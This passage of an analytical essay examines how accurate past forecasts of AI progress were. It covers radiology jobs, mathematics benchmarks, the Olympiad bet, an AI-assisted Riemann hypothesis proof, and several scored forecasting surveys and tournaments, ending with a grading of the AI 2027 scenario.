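Radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors, taught trainees and sometimes talked to patients. Hinton told Big Technology that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't particularly like people and spent all day reading scans. Some radiologists do work that way, and a reader of Mousa's article objected that the study covered only hospital staff and that many radiologists now read scans from home and hardly speak to anyone.

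Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more with CT. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that Americans' use of imaging rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hinton now gives rising demand as the first reason his forecast was wrong.

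That explanation fits the switch from film better than it fits AI so far. AI can't have raised demand for scans much if it has barely reduced the work of reading them. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that programs that flag possible findings can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every alert. British demand for CT and MRI scans still rose by 8% in 2024, while the workforce grew by 4.7%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*.

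Law and insurance also favour having a doctor sign off on scans. To sell a program that assists a radiologist, a company only has to show the FDA that the program matches products already on the market. A program that works without a doctor must also reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. Many malpractice policies cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. In the United States, Medicare paid doctors $7 extra per mammogram for using the earlier software alongside their own reading.

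Some hospital managers think regulation is the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge (Hall, *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*, 2026). The OECD's *NYC Health + Hospitals CEO Proposes Replacing Radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that he meant mammograms and X-rays, where the evidence for AI is strongest. But Ciurescu and colleagues concluded that even there, a decade of studies supports AI as a second reader, not as a replacement.

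### Wrong on timing, right on direction?

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He predicted that within a few years a radiologist and AI together would interpret most medical images. In 2026 he still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

This is a fair defence of Hinton's forecast about reading scans, since AI has improved steadily and hospitals are using more of it. But a forecast that something will happen eventually is almost impossible to prove wrong. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk in which Hinton said his timing was off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives a deadline of 2031, which people can check.

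The defence doesn't work for jobs, because the number of training posts rose when he had said it should fall to zero. He also can't have been talking only about image analysis when he said there were already plenty of radiologists. Asked in 2026 whether there would eventually be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

### A task and a job

Radiology has become a favourite example for people who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* presents it as a reason why AI won't replace human workers. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually exposed to AI, so the survival of their jobs should make everyone else more confident about their own.

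AI hasn't yet taken over reading most scans, so the past decade can't show what would happen to radiologists if it did. Other workers may also have less protection than radiologists. A software company can use code written by AI without a licensed professional signing it, and call centres may not get many more calls if answering them becomes cheaper. Mousa's conclusion is more limited than CNN's headline. She thinks radiology is a useful model for the first years after AI does well on tests of a job's tasks, but that a sharp increase in AI's abilities could lead to a different outcome.

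The case does show that forecasting whether AI will take over a task is different from forecasting what will happen to the job. Suppose AI took over all scan reading tomorrow, and the rest of a radiologist's work grew in line with the number of scans. Because reading takes 36% of radiologists' time, hospitals would need 36% fewer of them if the number of scans stayed the same, but as many as today if it rose by 56%. If reading took 90% of their time, hospitals would still need about 84% fewer radiologists after the same 56% rise.

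## Mathematics, from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts about radiologists overestimated AI partly because a job involves more than its main task. In mathematics the main task is nearly the whole job, since a proof is correct whoever finds it. Several groups wrote down probabilities for what AI would achieve in mathematics, which hardly anyone had done for Go or protein structure, and most of the results came sooner than these groups expected.

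### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a benchmark of problems from contests for top US high school students. A system has to work out each answer, not pick one from a list. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. When researchers released the benchmark in early 2021, the best AI model scored about 7%. The researchers found that larger models did only slightly better, and warned that substantial progress would require new algorithms. The newsletter Import AI called the benchmark "unbeatable" in a 2021 headline.

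Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group created MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest that August. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. For 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025.

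The record came from Minerva, a language model that Google published on the day the forecasts resolved. The best score before then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The timing doesn't fully explain the miss, though, because the forecasters expected only 21% even by June 2023.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made them look worse than they were. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, but it still gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50% by 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised by how optimistic the Hypermind forecasters were. He suspects that most AI researchers would have done even worse, but he knows of none who wrote down a forecast.

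A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that it might have helped to consider how fast scores usually rise on a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is only one example, chosen after the fact, but it would have been a good reason to allow for a jump. MATH was also the biggest surprise of the four benchmarks. Progress was slower than forecast on another of the four, which tests whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering, and far fewer people cite that result.

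### Forecasters who corrected themselves

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. He listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better ways of getting a model to reason step by step, and estimated how much each would add. The best score that June was 69.6%, which Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, placed at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 59% chance to a higher score. He had slightly overestimated progress, whereas nearly everyone had badly underestimated it the year before.

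Some of his reasoning was wrong. He forgot that larger models usually train on more data, and he did not expect the new record-holder to use much less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. He also points out that he made only two such forecasts, but Metaculus users gave a very similar one, so his result probably wasn't just luck.

Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, were slower to adjust. In a 2022 tournament, they were at first 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, a level Minerva had almost reached. They later raised their forecasts but still gave the eventual result only a 9.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts in the field gave it 21.4%. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy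 score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. So forecasters can correct a tendency to underestimate progress, at least over a single year and on a benchmark whose recent scores they know.

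### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, who write proofs for six problems over two days. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for a prediction on which they would differ. They chose whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano had first said under 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal cut-offs, as he explained on the betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

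Other people also gave probabilities:

| Forecaster | Chance of AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | 16% or more |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% |
| Early traders on Manifold, a play-money market | 40–58% |

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI's model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

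The table shows that not everyone was surprised. Traders on Manifold gave gold roughly even odds, although they were playing for points and the price swung widely at first. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a real-money bet on AI that someone made after OpenAI released GPT-4. But both groups in the tournament, whom a policymaker would most likely have consulted, gave gold less than a one-in-ten chance.

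The bet is better evidence than most remembered misses because Christiano and Yudkowsky picked the event before knowing the outcome and agreed how much it should count. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano did, so the result favours him by two to one. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. Yudkowsky's advantage is modest, since even he had not said that gold was likely.

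Christiano also said in advance that if AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would raise it less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. In 2025 both companies' systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano also warned that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly any trend. Few people had worked on getting machines to prove theorems, much as few had worked on Go before DeepMind.

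### From contests to theorems

AI researchers had expected research mathematics to take much longer. Katja Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey also asked when AI would prove new theorems comparable to those in top mathematics journals. The median answer was 2066, as Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Respondents expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, with mostly different respondents, the answers were 2037 for theorems and 2027 for the Putnam.

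These revisions were unusually large. Over the same six years, the forecast date for the typical milestone in the survey moved three years later, while the dates for theorems and the Putnam moved 29 and 24 years earlier. The 2022 forecast for theorems was still too late. The original Putnam forecast of 2051 was probably decades too late as well, since a system that can win gold at the Olympiad should also do well on the Putnam. The revised forecast of 2027 looks much closer.

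A good candidate for a publishable theorem arrived in August 2026, on a subject close to the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and hypothesized that all the inputs for which it equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some trivial cases. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

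Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's AI, Claude, raised that bound to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas. Anthropic's staff did little more than encourage it to keep going. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. If that result counts, the 2016 forecast was about forty years too slow and the 2022 forecast about eleven.

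Even then, the full hypothesis seemed out of reach. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described it as "no closer to being solved", and Maynard saw no way to reach a proof from the approaches Claude had used. On 20 November, about three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Maynard had been commenting on particular methods, and neither he nor the magazine had given a date, though people may well start quoting the August article as a failed forecast.

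The dates that forecasters did give were far too late. In November 2025, a year before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, 21 Metaculus users gave a median date of December 2059 for a proof, which was 33 years off. The figure appears beside the site's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), where 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%. The Riemann forecast came from a small group, however, and covered proofs by anyone, so the users may have been thinking mainly about how slowly people had progressed.

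Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully examined. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) separately found that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

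### What the experts had forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Before November 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collected forecasts about the others from 277 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

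If the probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it passes 50% in mid-2038, more than eleven years after the proof. However, the exact wording of the question makes the forecast look better than that. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set two conditions for a "yes":

- The Clay Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution, either an AI or people who say that AI helped them substantially.
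- If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that it probably could not have been produced without AI.

The institute's prize rules add a delay. A solution has to appear in a suitable publication, at least two years have to pass, and the solution has to gain general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, describes noticing this delay. He put the chance for 2027 at only 2%, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, and gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

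The Clay Institute responded to Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute requires mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it for the prize, and a computer check alone is not enough. Acceptance may take a while. The Lean version is complete, but Michael Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

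If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the institute can award the prize in 2029 at the earliest. The LEAP question requires only a report that a solution exists, not a prize, so the organisers could still decide on "yes" for 2027. If they follow the prize rules, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. Mayland's 2% forecast would then be very accurate, but because of the institute's procedures rather than the pace of AI progress.

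The 10% estimate for 2027 is therefore weak evidence that experts underestimated AI, since many mentioned the two-year rule. The 20% estimate for 2030 is better evidence, though some experts thought the rule made 2030 unlikely too. The 60% estimate for 2040 was not a miss, because the experts thought the event more likely than not.

One mathematician's written reason was that the AI of the time could get new results with known techniques but seemed incapable of truly creative mathematics. Others thought that language models could never do it and that researchers would need an entirely new kind of system. About a year later, Claude, a language model, contributed to a proof.

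The optimists were also partly wrong. Many relied on Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see it within a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as one about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof of November 2026 concerned a different problem and came from a different company. Mayland called the remark the biggest influence on his forecast, so he was more accurate than the panel for 2030 and 2040 partly because he trusted a claim that doesn't match what happened.

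### Why mathematics moved so fast

Unlike most other work, mathematics often has answers that a computer can check easily, which helps during training. To reach the record MATH score of 2023, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those, without anyone having to read them. Steinhardt thinks this step accounts for part of the improvement, even though the researchers meant it only to tidy up the format.

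Checking also helps a system search for a proof. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and a program such as Lean can pick it out, so the failures use only computing time. A self-driving car with the same success rate would be useless, because its passengers experience every failure. Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" describes this kind of work, in which nearly every attempt has to succeed.

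Practice material is plentiful too. A program can vary known problems, or propose new statements and try to prove or refute them, much as AlphaGo produced training games by playing against itself. This helps only if the system can solve some of the problems, because it learns nothing about how to succeed from those it never solves.

Finally, a proof doesn't have to be rolled out city by city, as driverless cars do, and Mayland's forecasts reflect this difference. He was more optimistic than the typical LEAP expert about the Millennium problems, but he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' median of 7.3%. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because each new city brings more regulation.

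### How far the case generalises

People who expect slow progress can object that contests and proofs are unusually clean tasks. The problems are stated exactly, and everyone can agree on whether an answer is right. A manager deciding whether to open a factory has neither advantage, and may wait years to learn whether the decision was good. Mohammed AlQuraishi made a similar point about protein structure prediction. On this view, forecasters should expect faster progress on tasks that are easy to check but have no reason to change their forecasts for other tasks.

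The objection is strong against anyone who infers a date for human-level AI directly from the Riemann proof. But sceptics have already had to revise their account of AI's limits once. In 2025, pessimists on the LEAP panel dismissed the Olympiad result because its problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The distinction was reasonable, but it implied that success in contests would not soon lead to success in research, which it did within about sixteen months of the Olympiad result.

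The systems were also less specialised than AlphaGo. OpenAI's researchers said they had not used a narrow method built for the Olympiad. Their model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so people had to grade them. A system that can write a long argument that experts accept might do the same in other subjects, but it is unclear how well, because even a proof in ordinary language is much easier to judge than a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

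The case is most relevant to work that, like mathematics, is easy to check. A programmer can run software against a set of tests, for example, though the tests may miss a fault that a proof checker would not. Forecasters who predict a late date for such work because it seems to require creativity are repeating an argument that failed in mathematics. If their reason is instead that mistakes would have serious consequences, or that nobody can tell quickly whether the work is good, they are relying on difficulties that did not arise in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

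## What scored sets of AI forecasts show

The best-known misses, such as those about Go and self-driving cars, come from forecasts that people happened to make and remember. A better test of bias is to collect many forecasts before the outcomes and score all of them. Several groups have done this for AI since 2016 and found errors in both directions. Forecasters often underestimated how fast language models' test scores would rise, and overestimated how fast robots would improve and how fast computing power and public concern would grow.

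### What makes a set of forecasts fair

A set of forecasts is a fair reference class if it meets four conditions. Someone must choose the questions before the outcomes are known, and later count all of them, including the dull ones. The forecasters must state dates and probabilities, and each forecast must be able to turn out wrong in either direction.

Most collections don't meet all of these conditions. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series of reviews, found that the predictions it covered mostly overestimated AI. But the reviewer picked predictions that were easy to find, and warned that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. The public timelines that Armstrong and Sotala analysed have a similar weakness, because they came from people who chose to announce a date.

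The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades every one, which makes its record unusually complete. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. But a prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too fast, since it is still right if the event happens the next day. Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts have the opposite limitation, because they are wrong only if the event happens before the date he gave.

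### Counting too soon

Even a complete set of forecasts can mislead if it is scored too early, a problem called censoring. Suppose forecasters give eleven events the same median date, year 10, and the events happen one a year from year 5 to year 15. The forecasts are unbiased, since five events come early, one on time and five late. But someone who counts at the end of year 7 sees only three events, all early, and may conclude that forecasters underestimate progress. The count is fair once year 10 is over, because the five events still to come can already be counted as late.

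Censoring can also make forecasters look too optimistic. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so every forecast of it whose date has passed was too early, and none can yet be shown to be too late. This would be true even if most current forecasts were decades too late.

A scorer can assess forecasts in two ways without waiting for every predicted date to pass. One is to ask forecasters for a value on a fixed day, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of June, because that question resolves on the same day whether progress is fast or slow. The other is to add up the probabilities. If forecasters give each of twenty events a 30% chance of happening by 2023, six should have happened by then, and the scorer can compare that with the actual number.

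### AI researchers in 2016

Katja Grace's 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. For each milestone, many of them gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

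The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore tested whether different dates would have improved their score. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone one and a half times sooner, so they had the overall pace about right. Levermore estimated that their probabilities implied about nine milestones would have happened, and he judged that ten had.

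The score is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although they would have needed to guess the right percentage. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to the researchers. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for the deadline as 10%, when it was probably higher.

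Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The researchers gave eight of the milestones at least a 50% chance of happening by the deadline, but only four did. The other four were three feats of computer game play and folding laundry. For the remaining 24 milestones, the researchers' probabilities implied that about four would happen, but six did, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. These are small numbers, but they show how a panel can look unbiased overall while predicting progress that is too fast on one kind of task and too slow on another.

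Alexander graded the same survey in 2023 and saw no consistent bias, since six milestones came earlier than forecast and six came later. But censoring skews his count. All six early milestones had a median forecast date of 2026, so in 2023 they could be early but not yet late. Among milestones whose median date had passed by the end of 2022, nearly all were late and none was early.

The 2026 dates have since passed too, so 28 of the 32 milestones could now be counted fairly, but nobody seems to have published that count.

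### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. When Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023, he found nine milestones that had come earlier than the median forecast and none that had come later. The forecasts looked very poor this time, but the count can't show whether they were biased overall. The earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

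His more informative finding is that eight of the nine milestones happened before the date by which the researchers had given them only a 10% chance of happening. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

Three of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the researchers expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Grace's team had kept such questions so that the survey would match the one from 2016. These answers show that many researchers did not know what AI could already do outside their specialty, or assumed that the answer to a question about the future could not be "now". The answers are not evidence that the researchers misjudged future progress.

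That leaves at least five milestones that were met after the survey but before their 10% date, compared with the roughly three we would expect in the long run. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey closed, met most of them at once, so they are closer to one large surprise about language models than to five separate ones.

Alexander suspects that many respondents give a wait that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, regardless of the year in which they are asked. In 2016 they put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, which turned out to be about right. In 2022 they gave similar estimates, even though some of those tasks were only months away. The order in which they expected AI to reach milestones also had almost no correlation with the actual order. In both surveys, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* was among the tasks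 they expected soonest, but AI had still not done it when Alexander wrote.

AI researchers expected human-level AI sooner after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2060 of the previous survey. In the six years before that previous survey, the date had moved by only one year. Their forecasts for 32 individual tasks changed much less, with 21 moving earlier, 11 moving later, and an average shift of one year. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a larger revision among Metaculus users, whose median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

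When people revise a forecast before the outcome is known, they show that they now think they expected progress to be too slow, but the new date could be wrong as well. Wording also changes the answers by more than most revisions do. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, rather than every *task*, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. Researchers who named the year in which human-level AI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while others who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. If phrasing can double a group's answer, its forecast is too imprecise to show a bias of a few years.

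Survey results may also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked for uneven participation in 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but they could compare only characteristics they could observe.

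### Two tournaments

Tournament organisers choose forecasters who are used to giving probabilities, and often pay them for accuracy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

Forecasters on these questions gave a probability for each range of possible values, so Prieto could check where each result fell in the forecast. If a forecast gave an 80% chance to scores below 60, and the score was 60, the result fell at the 80th percentile. If forecasters are unbiased, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. If the results bunch near the top, the forecasts were too low.

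Over all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, but by so little that it could be chance. An earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to predict faster progress than happened. Neither analysis supports the idea that forecasters generally underestimate AI.

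Prieto's results fit a popular view that AI does surprisingly well on tests but affects the world less than people expect, though Prieto doubted that the questions were good enough to establish this. The questions on computing power were mostly about the world's top supercomputers, which run scientific simulations more than they train AI. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasters weren't very accurate either, and about 30% of their final forecasts scored worse than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

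The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, as the institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about AI benchmarks and contests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
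|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad question is subject to censoring, because it asked in which year AI would first win gold and so could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won. Without that question, the averages rise to 12.2% and 30%, which are still low. The other three results are not independent, because better language models raised all three scores.

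The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their mistakes about AI therefore did not come from a general habit of expecting technology to progress slowly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of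 departing from a trend because of a persuasive story.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in the previous two sets. For 2025, AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people took part. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025, with results from Epoch AI.

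| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
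| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median benchmark forecasts were about right overall. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Their accuracy was partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and about two thirds of the forecasters on the public leaderboard answered after that.

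These forecasters were also unusual. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Despite its short timelines, the group forecast barely half of the actual revenue.

Part of that error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated figure for OpenAI. The correct starting value was about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated figure explains around 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

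Other people have overestimated revenue. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation from early 2026, called this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. But a reader pointed out that it was not yet April, so the forecast still had about three months to run.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Many of them had argued that AI would struggle to invent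 a truly new weapon, which was one route to a higher rating. They were wrong about the other route, because they did not expect AI to give novices meaningful help.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. The conventional wisdom is that people make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness. That pattern fits the Metaculus results up to 2023 quite well, but a forecaster who adjusted for it when predicting 2025 would have done worse.

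### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The scenario includes many dated figures that can be checked against events. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

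The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged them within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. On one measure of coding ability, progress was slightly ahead of the corrected forecast but a third slower than in the group's original graph, which contained an error.

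The grading meets most of the conditions for a fair test, although the forecasters did it themselves. But a scenario's dates can differ from its writers' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median date of 2030 for the AI coder that the scenario placed in March 2027. The 65% figure therefore shows that the scenario was too fast for 2025, but not how much too fast the writers' own forecasts were.

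When the group graded the scenario again in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Some of that rise may be real, since AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported in April that AI agents were getting better at coding faster than the group had expected. But the August grading left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The two percentages therefore don't measure quite the same thing. The biggest error in the new set was the prediction that public concern would rise much faster than it did, the same mistake as in the AI Digest survey.

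### Early results for 2026

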